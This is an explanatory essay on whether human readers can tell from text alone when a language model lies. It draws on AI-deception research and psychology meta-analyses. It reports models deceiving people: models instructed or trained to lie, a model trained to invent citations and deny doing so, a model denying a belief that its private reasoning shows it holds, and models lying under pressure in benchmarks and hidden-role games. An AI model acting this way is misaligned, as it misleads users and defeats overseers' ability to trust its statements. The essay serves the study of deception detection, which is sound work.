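# Whether people can tell when a language model is lying from its text alone

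## What counts as a lie by a language model, and how detection is scored

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. Such models get many questions right and some wrong, and under certain conditions they give wrong answers to questions they otherwise get right. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people catch each other's lies, and computer scientists have more recently built tests of whether a model's statements match what it in some sense knows. Both fields help answer whether a person can notice just by reading that a model is giving a wrong answer it would otherwise get right, but they use the word "lie" somewhat differently.

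*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says the Eiffel Tower is in London. Almost any reader will see that the answer is false, but to call it a lie, the reader would have to know that the model had "Paris" available and wrote "London" anyway. The sentence alone doesn't show this, because a tiny, badly trained model might write the same words by mistake. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, gave false answers of this kind because the experimenters told it to lie. For example, it said the capital of France was New York City.

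Evidence that a statement is a lie has to come from outside the statement. A workable definition is that a model lies when it makes a statement and there is independent evidence that the model represents that statement as false. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a similar definition.

### Lies, errors, orders and games

An honest error is a false statement from a model that lacks the correct information. For example, a model will get events wrong when they happened after its training data end, and nobody would expect its answers to show signs of insincerity.

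Fabrication is a wider term, since a fabrication can be either an error or a lie. It means false content that a model presents as fact, whether or not it "knows" better, such as an invented court case or a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Many people call this hallucination, but Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the word has no agreed definition, so lies can be counted as a kind of hallucination or as something separate. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates them by two conditions: a lying model knows the true answer, and it has an incentive to give another, either because someone told it to lie or because lying serves some other goal, such as making a sale. Most fabrications probably don't meet the first condition, but some do. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to make up plausible academic citations whenever a user asked about AI safety, and to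 deny doing so. To a reader, a fake reference from this model looks the same as one from a model that is simply mistaken.

An instructed falsehood is a false statement that someone told the model to produce. Much of the experimental evidence concerns these because they are easy to make. Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, used 17 prompts such as "Lie when answering the following question". An instructed falsehood meets the definition of a lie if the model answers correctly without the instruction, but whoever wrote the instruction made the decision to mislead. The reader often can't see the instruction, since a company that deploys a chatbot can put it in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts. The reader is still deceived, and it may make most sense to attribute that deception to the company. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss a related possibility,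 that people can use AI systems to generate assertions by proxy.

Findings about lies a model was told to tell may not apply to lies it tells without being asked. Cooney and colleagues found that automated lie detectors did much worse on lies instilled by training than on lies requested in a prompt, and there is no obvious reason why human readers wouldn't have the same problem.

In a hidden-role game such as Mafia, some players have secret roles and must mislead the others. A model that says "I'm an innocent villager" after being told it is the killer is saying something false, and it had been given the truth. But everyone in the game agreed to be misled. The players also know that somebody is lying, which a person asking a chatbot about a rash does not, and this affects how suspicious they are.

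### Showing that a model knows better

To test whether a model's false answer is a lie, researchers usually ask the question again without the pressure to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and set to give its most probable answer. They then counted a wrong answer to one of these questions under a lying prompt as a lie. They also added invented facts, such as facts about fictional characters, and supplied the correct answer in the prompt so that any departure from it was unambiguous.

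Because one right answer might be luck, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked each model three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers were inconsistent, the benchmark recorded the model as having no belief on the point, and nothing the model said about it could count as a lie. If they were consistent, a statement the model made under pressure counted as a lie when it contradicted the belief shown in its neutral answers, and that belief counted as inaccurate when it contradicted the truth. Another language model made these classifications and agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, so the benchmark's labels carry some noise.

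Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of about 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (about −0.60). Checking only whether answers were true would not have distinguished accurate beliefs from honesty.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) sets out three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The first is clear evidence in the conversation, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user that it passed. The second is a neutral comparison, in which removing only the element that creates an incentive reverses the model's answer. The third is training that the model could only have done well on by absorbing the fact. A reader who has the whole conversation can in principle catch a lie on the first ground, because the contradiction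 is in the text, but not on the other two. The paper gives the example of two models that issue the same denial of the same hidden goal, where one is telling the truth and the other is lying.

Cooney and colleagues looked for stronger evidence that a model holds a belief by checking whether the belief affects its behavior in other tasks. They trained a model to assume its user was a woman. When it translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine participle, *allée*. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about that. In its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering, which users often don't see), it noted that it did know and should deny it. This is about the strongest evidence available, and such evidence is uncommon. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of "model organisms",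 models that researchers had trained to have a hidden fault, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might only have learned to say it automatically.

Testing lie detection is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore only build test sets from lies that some method can detect, and nobody knows how representative those lies are.

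### Whose belief counts when a model plays a part

Role-play is a problem for the neutral-question test. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, gives it reason to believe there has been a breach, and has the President ask whether everything is secure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave this scenario to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The model assured the President that all was well and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze in the style of a novel. MASK's rules count this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought it was misleading anyone, any more than an actor does.

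Their other experiment suggests the opposite. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to this under questioning and was very hard to talk out of it. With the MASK characters, inviting it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They interpret the Qwen case as a change of belief. If they are right, a model that says "I am Qwen" is honestly mistaken, even though it gives its real name when nobody has told it otherwise. Comparing its statement with its answer to the neutral question would then wrongly label the statement a lie.

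von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the matter by stipulation. They sample five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role, call a consistent answer its default belief, and count anything that contradicts this as a lie, whatever part the model is playing. A model that plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood is lying by this rule. Their reason is practical: the user comes away with the same false content either way. For research on automatic warnings that seems sensible to me­chanical purposes, but it is an awkward rule for research on human readers. A well-played conspiracy theorist sounds like a person who means it. Readers who look for insincerity in such a text will fail to find any, and the failure will say more about the labelling than about them.

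### Whether models can lie at all

Some writers think it is a mistake to say that language models lie. An article in The Conversation argued that ChatGPT can make false statements but cannot lie, because it is not a moral agent and offers no assurance that what it says is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter is someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. On this view, chatbots cannot care, so everything they produce is bullshit, even when it is true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers usually take lying to involve an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, and deceiving to involve an intention to cause a false belief. They add that it is highly controversial whether even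 the best models have beliefs or intentions, or make assertions.

A milder version accepts words like "belief" and "intention" but applies them to something other than the model itself. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026, working draft) discusses an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, in which someone sets up a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, though the underlying model encodes their true values. In Shanahan and his co-authors' view, the chatbot plays a character who deceives, and the beliefs and the dishonest intention belong to that character.

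Deception by a language model can be defined by its behaviour, without reference to what the model wants. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, from training or from context, and if a credulous recipient would advance the instructions the model is following by acting on it. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires slightly more, namely that the system be able to produce false beliefs in others in order to achieve its own goals.

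Williams and colleagues object that a purely behavioural definition won't serve people who hope to find lies by inspecting a model's internal workings, which assumes that something inside differs when the model lies. The objection is fair for that project but has much less force when the question is what readers can tell. Scoring a reader requires the reader's verdict on each message and a label for whether the model gave the opposite answer when nobody pressed it. The car buyer pays too much whether the dishonesty belongs to a character, a program or a dealership. The term "bullshit" fits an invented citation rather well but fits the car seller badly, because a system that quotes the right price to a neutral enquirer and a wrong one to a customer is, in at least a thin sense, keeping track of the right price.

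### Falsehood and insincerity

A historian can mark the errors in a model's account of the Congress of Vienna without judging whether the model knew they were errors. She relies on her knowledge of the subject, and could check a printed encyclopedia the same way. A reader who knows nothing about the Congress has to rely on the manner of the text, such as whether it hedges, how much detail it gives, and whether the tone seems off. That reader is trying to detect insincerity, or at least unreliability, which is a different task with a different success rate.

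A statement can be true and still be deceptive, in which case a fact-checker would pass it. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of a person who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to seem educated. The same can happen when a model has a wrong belief and is pushed into making a correct statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that, by their definition, a knowing falsehood can be objectively true.

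An experiment can ask readers whether a statement is true or whether the model is being honest, and a good score on one question is weak evidence of ability on the other. If every false statement in a study is a lie and every true one is sincere, readers who know the subject can score well at detecting lies just by recognizing which statements are false. Only a comparison of lies with honest errors, which are also false, can show whether readers detect insincerity.

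### Accuracy, bias and discrimination

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of judgements that are right. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge leans towards calling messages true or false. People tend to judge messages true more often than false, whatever the messages are, which psychologists call truth bias. Accuracy also doesn't show the base rate, the share of messages in a given setting that are lies.

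Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, offers a way to take the leaning out. Suppose that every message leaves a judge with some degree of suspicion, that lies on average leave more of it than truths do, and that the judge says "lie" whenever the suspicion passes a certain threshold. How far apart lies and truths sit on this scale is the judge's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). Where the threshold sits is the judge's bias. The formula is

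$$d' = z(\text{lies called lies}) - z(\text{truths called lies})$$

where both quantities in brackets are proportions, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who calls lies and truths "lie" equally often has a d′ of zero and is guessing, however often he says "lie".

Here is an invented example. Two judges each read 100 lies and 100 truths.

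| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 70 | 45 |
| Truths called lies | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Messages judged true | 50% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.52 |

If judge A labels 70% of 100 lies and 30% of 100 truths as lies, and judge B labels 45% and 5%, both get 140 of 200 right. Their sensitivity (d′) differs, though. It is z(0.70) − z(0.30) = 1.05 for A and z(0.45) − z(0.05) = 1.52 for B. B separates lies from truths considerably better than A, but is no more accurate because it rarely says "lie". With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, B would get about 78% right.

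If only one message in ten is a lie, A still scores 70% and B scores 90%, but a judge who calls every message true without reading it also scores 90%. Half of the messages that B calls lies are lies, compared with about one in five for A. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the messages were lies. In most experiments half the messages are lies, which is probably far more than an ordinary chatbot user meets.

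(d′ has its own weaknesses. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for lies and truths, and it breaks down when a judge catches every lie or none, so that researchers have to adjust the extreme proportions slightly.)

### The lens model

A low d′ shows that readers detect lies poorly, but not why. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed that people perceive what they can't observe directly through a "lens" of things they can observe. A reader can't observe a model's sincerity, but can observe cues such as hedges, apologies, length, confident phrasing or an exact date. A cue helps only if it is actually associated with falsehood (its validity) and the reader's judgement follows it (its use).

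Suppose a reader relies on a single cue, hedging, which correlates 0.10 with falsehood, and the reader's verdicts correlate 0.60 with hedging. Hedging then contributes 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 to the correlation between the verdicts and the facts, which is very little. Even if the reader followed hedges perfectly, the figure would be only 0.10. If hedging instead correlated −0.10 with falsehood, a reader who still took it as a sign of falsehood would do worse than chance.

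For many cues at once, Brunswik's successors wrote:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, achievement, is the correlation between the reader's judgements and the truth of the matter.
- $R_e$ is how well the cues, taken together in the best weighting, predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well the cues predict the reader's judgements, that is, how consistently the reader goes by them.
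- $G$ is how closely the reader's weighting of the cues matches the best one.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the cues leave unexplained on each side.

Readers' success depends on how valid the listed cues are, how well readers weight them and how consistently they apply those weights. Readers can also use information outside the list, such as knowledge of the subject. If the listed cues are all matters of style, a reader who knows where the Eiffel Tower is does well through $C$ and might have a $G$ of zero.

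The first product is zero if any of its factors is zero, and research on human writers suggests that $R_e$ may be close to zero. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for statements, some of which the writers didn't believe, and then measured the verbal cues that earlier research had linked to deception. In three collections of texts, in German and English, the cues had negligible correlations with whether the writer was sincere. If a text contains no useful cues, training readers to look for them won't help. Whether falsehoods written by models carry better cues has to be tested, and the answer could differ between honest errors, which might come with signs of uncertainty, and lies that a model tells fluently on instruction.

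### What "text alone" leaves out

A person judging from text alone has only the model's words, general knowledge, and perhaps some idea of who set the model up and why.

The reader can't look anything up, so they can spot a fabricated reference only from its appearance. They also can't rephrase the question, or start a fresh conversation and ask neutrally, which is how Ren and colleagues decide whether a statement is a lie. They can't see the numerical activity inside the network or any private reasoning the model writes before it answers. In the French translation case, the private reasoning revealed the lie at once, while the visible reply was an ordinary polite disclaimer.

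If two models give the same denial in the same words, one truthfully and one not, readers who see only the text will call both denials lies equally often. Their sensitivity (d′) on such pairs is therefore exactly zero, whether they are experts or novices.

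## How well people detect human lies, with and without watching the speaker

How well people detect one another's lies is an obvious benchmark for how well they detect a language model's. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged lies and truths from 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, about 41 people judged 16 messages, each a little under a minute long. The judges didn't know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot.

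Most of the speakers lied because a researcher asked them to, for example about their opinions or something they had seen. They knew the truth, so these were lies in the strict sense. The closest equivalent in a language model is a falsehood it was instructed to tell. More than half of the groups of speakers had no particular incentive to be believed.

Judges who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" were right 54.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best group of judges reached 73% and the worst 31%, but most of the extreme results came from groups that made few judgements. After allowing for chance differences between samples, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

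Judges correctly identified 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies. They called about 57% of messages true, a tendency known as truth bias. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so much of the difference between studies came from how suspicious the judges were rather than how well they could tell lies from truths.

### What 54% is worth

Since judges called 47.55% of lies and 38.66% of truths "lie", their discrimination was

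$$d' = z(0.4755) - z(0.3866) \approx -0.06 + 0.29 = 0.23$$

Bond and DePaulo computed d′ separately for each of 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. A judge with a d′ of 0.23 who sees one lie and one truth will find the lie more suspicious about 56% of the time.

In the experiments, where usually half the messages were lies, judges were right about 56% of the time when they called a message a lie. If 5% of messages were lies and judges behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 messages they would flag about 24 of the 50 lies and about 367 of the 950 truths as lies. About 6% of the flagged messages would actually be lies, compared with 5% of all messages and about 4% of the messages the judges accepted.

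Total accuracy in this setting would rise to about 61%, because most of the messages are true and judges recognize truths better than lies. Someone who believed every message would score 95%. The 61% figure assumes that judges stay equally suspicious when lies become rare, and they might not. Bond and DePaulo point out that people have some idea of where to expect lies, and that liars have some idea of where people trust them.

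### Watching, listening and reading

Judges who watched silent video of the speaker did worst, with an average accuracy of 50.5%, barely better than guessing. Those who only heard the speaker were right 53.0% of the time, and those with both picture and sound 54.0%. These averages come from different studies, but accuracy was also lowest with silent video in experiments that compared the media directly.

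In ten direct comparisons reported by Bond and DePaulo, people who read a transcript detected lies better than people who watched silent video. Readers didn't differ significantly from people who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. With so few comparisons, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that people who have the words lose much by not seeing the speaker's face. Of Bond and DePaulo's results, this is the most relevant to chatbots, which have no face to watch. It is only mildly encouraging, because people who could both see and hear the speaker were right just 54% of the time.

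The medium also affected how trusting judges were. They believed 59% of messages they only heard and 52% of those they only saw. In five comparisons, people who read transcripts believed speakers less often than people who saw and heard them did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented by guilt, and that because this image is mainly visual, they tend to apply it when watching silent video. That might explain the low trust in silent video, but not why readers were less trusting than people who watched with sound.

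In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts were no better than everyone else at telling lies from truths. Across the wider literature, they were somewhat more inclined to disbelieve people. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman think a minority of people are very good at detecting particular kinds of lie. Bond and DePaulo disagree because short tests produce some high scores by luck. After correcting for this, they found that people differed little in their ability to detect lies. Speakers differed more in how credible they seemed, and a liar who seems credible is believed more often than a truthful person who doesn't.

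More confident judges are not reliably more accurate. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes an earlier meta-analysis in which people felt surer of their verdict after hearing a truth than after hearing a lie, whichever verdict they gave. So judges may sense a faint difference that they don't use in their verdicts. Hartwig and Bond doubt that relying on intuition would improve accuracy much, because the signs of lying are so weak.

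### Weak cues and wrong cues

People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a lack of eye contact, or because liars give few signs of any kind. Hartwig and Bond tested these two common explanations against each other with the lens model, which separates how valid a cue is from how closely judgements follow it.

The belief about eye contact is widespread. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them concerned gaze. Levine (2018) notes that such beliefs hold across cultures, religions and languages. But people's judgements don't follow their stated beliefs very closely. Hartwig and Bond collected correlations between 66 cues and judges' suspicions from 153 groups of speakers, and about 30 of the cues were more strongly linked to suspicion than averted gaze was. The table gives a selection of the cues, with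 figures for actual lying mainly from an earlier meta-analysis. A negative number means that the cue was associated with telling the truth, or with being believed.

| Cue | Correlation with judges' suspicion | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Account seems ambivalent or inconsistent | .49 | .19 |
| Account is plausible | −.47 | −.11 |
| Speaker sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
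| Account is detailed | −.37 | −.20 |
| Account is logically structured | −.34 | −.16 |
| Speaker averts gaze | .28 | .05 |

Judges interpret all of these cues in the right direction but rely on them much too heavily. Across 57 cues, correlation strength averaged .25 with suspicion and .09 with actual lying. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges clearly read backwards. The worst mismatch in the table is competence, which had the strongest correlation with being believed but almost none with honesty, although the honesty figure is based on only 90 speakers.

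Real judges can combine several cues, so Hartwig and Bond also looked at studies that had predicted lying from two or more at once. The cues together correlated .36 with whether the speaker was lying and .63 with whether judges thought so. The overall correlation between judgements and the truth was .21, which gave them this decomposition:

$$.21 = .36 \times .63 \times .93$$

The last number, .93, is the matching index, $G$ in the lens-model equation, and it is so high that judges could gain little by weighting the cues better. The smallest number, .36, depends on the speakers. In lens-model studies of other subjects, cues predicted the thing being judged with an average correlation of .80, and people's accuracy averaged .56.

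The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it directly. They divided .21 by the other two numbers, assuming that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the listed cues. If judges pick up as much beyond those cues as they do in other tasks, the index falls to between .73 and .86. The .21 is also on an awkward scale, because Bond and DePaulo derived it partly from how much judges differ from one another. Calculated from individual verdicts, the hit rates of 61.3% and 47.6% give a correlation of only about .09. The cue-by-cue comparison is probably better evidence that people use roughly the right signs.

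If this is right, teaching people the correct cues shouldn't help much, and it mostly hasn't. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, training in either real or made-up cues improved performance slightly, perhaps because the trainees tried harder.

### The habit of believing

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people normally take a message as honest without weighing up whether it is. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency, a motive to deceive or a warning from someone else. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) summarize the theory's reasoning that believing people is usually the right policy, because most people lie only when the truth gets in the way of what they want, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies.

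On this account, truth bias isn't really a failure. If 5% of statements are lies, someone who believes everything judges far more accurately than the typical person in Bond and DePaulo's data. Truth bias becomes a problem when lies are common or harmful and nothing prompts suspicion. The theory also suggests that laboratory experiments are rather artificial, because asking people whether a statement is a lie prompts them to be suspicious. Bond and DePaulo likewise suspect that their 57% figure understates how readily people believe each other in daily life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data from Levine's perspective, with particular attention to the usual equal mix of lies and truths.

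Evidence on how people discover lies outside the laboratory fits the theory. Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people describing lies they had uncovered seldom mentioned how the liar behaved while lying. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people.

Bond and DePaulo explain truth bias by arguing that calling a statement a lie means calling a person a liar, which people are reluctant to do. This predicts that people will be more trusting when they deal with the speaker directly. Judges who talked to the speaker did believe more messages, about 65%, compared with about 56% for those who only observed the conversation. Truth-default theory could probably explain that result too, but the two explanations may make different predictions about language models. If people believe others mainly to avoid giving offence, they should be less inclined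 to believe a chatbot, whereas a habit of taking statements at face value could apply equally to chatbots.

People are reluctant to accuse someone of lying even when a computer makes the accusation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, along with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector. The higher the detector's confidence, the further people departed from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying. This was partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies.

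### Lies in writing

Psychologists have several reasons to expect lies to be worded differently from the truth. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars should write shorter and simpler texts. Accounts of invented events should mention fewer sights, sounds, times and places than accounts of remembered ones. Liars might also hedge more and say "I" less, to distance themselves from what they are saying. But these patterns aren't universal, as some studies have found that liars use "I" less in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones.

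The argumentative texts collected by Velutharambath and colleagues are a hard test of this idea. The usual cues had almost no connection with the writer's sincerity, and checking the facts couldn't reveal it either, because some writers sincerely defended false statements and others insincerely defended true ones. The researchers also worried that arguing for a position might persuade writers to believe it, so in two of the three collections they asked writers for their beliefs both before and after writing.

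Velutharambath and colleagues then gave the texts to a range of automatic classifiers. Several of these did well on older collections of lies, but all performed near chance on the new texts. Language models given the task as a plain instruction, including the larger ones, called most of the texts honest. When told to reason step by step, the models shifted towards calling texts deceptive. The researchers conclude that earlier successes came largely from quirks of particular datasets. Some cues correlated weakly with lying in the older English datasets, but the useful cues differed from one dataset to the next.

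A person arguing for a position has no event to remember or invent, so missing sensory detail is unlikely to give them away. Lies about experience might be easier to spot. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had about 1,000 people write a true account of something that had happened to them, then rewrite it with lies that would gain them some advantage. The deceptive versions were still about two-thirds true, and the lies often drew on the writers' other experiences. A language model trained on these texts told the two versions apart with 64% accuracy.

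Automatic methods do better than that on average. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of work in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4%, after adjustment to an even mix of lies and truths, and newer techniques, including large language models, had not raised it much. Human experts who score transcripts against a checklist reach about 70%, so Loconte, Festor and colleagues think verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70–75%.

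Even this may be optimistic. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about 42% of reports concerned fake reviews. Fewer than a quarter of the classifiers were tested on a dataset separate from their training data, and those were less accurate. The estimated accuracy for face-to-face experiments was 62%. But the results show that some kinds of text contain more information about lying than untrained readers extract. In one study of interview transcripts, ordinary readers were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and the best classifier 77.3%.

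Untrained readers may be able to close some of this gap by judging a message only on how detailed it is, a rule that Verschuere and colleagues (2023) tested. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues list this rule among several aids, including structured checklists and special interview techniques, that can help people reach around 70% accuracy.

That is a surprisingly good result for a single cue. In Hartwig and Bond's table, detail correlates only −.20 with lying, and a judge who applied a cue of that strength perfectly would be right a little under 60% of the time. Automated methods that rely on one verbal cue also score between 55% and 60%. A person's overall sense of how detailed an account is may work better than a count of details, or the statements in the more successful experiments may have happened to differ more in detail than most lies and truths do. In either case, the rule works because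 liars find it hard or risky to make up particulars, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to have the same difficulty.

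## Spotting the deceiver in hidden-role games

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a moderator secretly makes a few players killers and the rest townspeople. The killers know one another, while the townspeople know only their own role. Each night the killers choose a victim, and each day the survivors argue about who the killers are and vote someone out. The town wins by removing every killer, and the killers win once they make up about half of the survivors.

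Researchers like these games because everything happens through talk and the moderator has a list of each player's role. They can score every guess against the list and work out how often a random guess would be right. But the list records roles rather than lies, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

### Wolves and villagers

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 5,404 public remarks that 12 models made over 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Each game had 12 players, all of them models. Four were on the wolves' side, four were ordinary villagers, and four were villagers with special powers, such as the seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night. Special roles affect what players talk about (a seer talks about inspections, for example), so differences between all the wolves and everyone else would partly reflect their roles.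 The researchers therefore mainly compared ordinary wolves (1,394 remarks) with ordinary villagers (1,791). They counted words from 12 dictionary categories and adjusted for the length of the remark and the model that made it.

Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more words expressing uncertainty. The adjusted differences were 0.074 and 0.072 dictionary hits per 100 words, both statistically reliable but tiny. A randomly chosen wolf remark would score higher than a randomly chosen villager remark about 52% of the time on certainty and about 51% of the time on uncertainty, counting ties as half. A reader would therefore gain almost nothing by distrusting either confident or hesitant speakers.

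Emotional emphasis gave the clearest separation, about 57% on the same measure. The difference depended almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), as when a wolf complained that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence". It vanished when the researchers dropped *tai* from the dictionary. Wolves also used less aggressive language than villagers, which most players probably wouldn't expect.

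Three Chinese speakers who knew the game then rated 392 of the remarks on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing who had made them. Wolves scored higher on four behaviors: defending themselves at disproportionate length (by 0.42 points), presenting themselves as trustworthy or fair (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and showing emotion (0.19). They didn't score reliably higher on confident claims with little basis or on vague appeals to loyalty.

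These ratings look more useful than the word counts, but they have two problems. The researchers chose the four behaviors partly because those behaviors separated wolves from villagers when two language models rated remarks from largely the same games, so the differences may be somewhat inflated. Also, nobody asked the three raters which speakers they thought were wolves, so in the lens model's terms, the ratings are evidence about cue validity but not about cue use. The raters noticed when a speaker protested too much, but they might not have taken it as a sign that the speaker was a wolf.

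The judges were five language models rather than people. Each read a single remark, along with two labeled wolf remarks and two labeled villager remarks that the model that made it had produced in other games, and decided which side the speaker was on. Half the remarks came from wolves, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 60.8% and 70.2% with the labeled examples and between 52.9% and 60.8% without them. The test without examples is closer to the situation of a person reading a chatbot's text, who rarely has samples of its honest and dishonest speech to compare.

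Cui and colleagues also report the share of wolf remarks that one judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, correctly identified. It caught only 15% without examples and 41% with two examples of each kind of remark. Its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 60.8%, but the figures imply that its d′ rose only from about 0.55 to 0.64, so the examples mostly made it more willing to accuse.

### A wolf is not always lying

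A wolf that says "I'm a villager" is lying, but a wolf also makes remarks that may be true, such as "Player 3 abstained yesterday", and gives opinions about other players that have no clear truth value. A villager who accuses an innocent player is wrong but sincere. Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any of the remarks were true, and they say their findings concern language associated with a role rather than verified lying.

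Wolves also know more than villagers and want the opposite outcome, and both differences could affect how wolves talk. For example, a wolf might sound strangely sure that player 7 is innocent because it knows who the wolves are. That confidence would be a real clue that the speaker is a wolf, even though the statement is true.

High accuracy at picking out the wolves doesn't show that a text classifier (a program trained on labeled examples) can detect lies. One classifier separated the wolves' side from everybody else with 85.7% accuracy. But the same kind of classifier separated the seers, witches, hunters and guards from the ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and all of those players are on the same side. It must have been picking up how players in different roles talk, and it could have been doing the same with the wolves.

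Cui and colleagues tried to get around this by holding the situation fixed. At 200 points where a villager had spoken, they gave six models the preceding conversation and asked each for the next remark under different instructions. Models told that they were wolves but should speak as ordinary villagers used more certain language (by 0.164 hits per 100 words) than models told simply that they were villagers. The wolves hadn't learned who their teammates were, so private knowledge can't explain the change. But the instruction changed both the model's role and its goal, and a model told to sound like a villager may speak more emphatically than one simply told it is a villager. Again, nobody checked whether the remarks were false.

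### Whether models hide better than people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, concluded that models deceive better than people in conversation. They ran 35 ten-player games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and compared them with 28 human games from an earlier study. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day and guessed which two players were mafia. The researchers had removed the lines that revealed the roles of players who were voted out.

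On average, the detector correctly named at least one of the two mafia members in 52.27% of the model transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones. Random guessing would do so in 37.77% and 40.29%, respectively. The detector named both correctly in 8.09% of the model transcripts and 12.64% of the human ones.

| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one found | Human games: at least one found |
|---|---|---|
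| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

The overall gap is a little over 6 percentage points. About 2.5 points arise because the human games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. Chance could easily produce the rest in samples of this size. The averages also count the same game up to four times, once for each day, so the 198 transcripts provide less evidence than 198 separate games would. Kao and colleagues describe the result as consistent whatever the day, but on day 4 the detector did better on the model games. That row compares only 9 games with 8, so it is very weak evidence, as are most of the other rows taken singly.

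A larger problem is that the two sets of transcripts differ greatly in length. The models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about 6. The models also sent more messages, so a typical model game ran to nearly 30,000 words, compared with around 430 for a typical human game. Kao and colleagues reject the possibility that so much text overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as the transcripts got longer.

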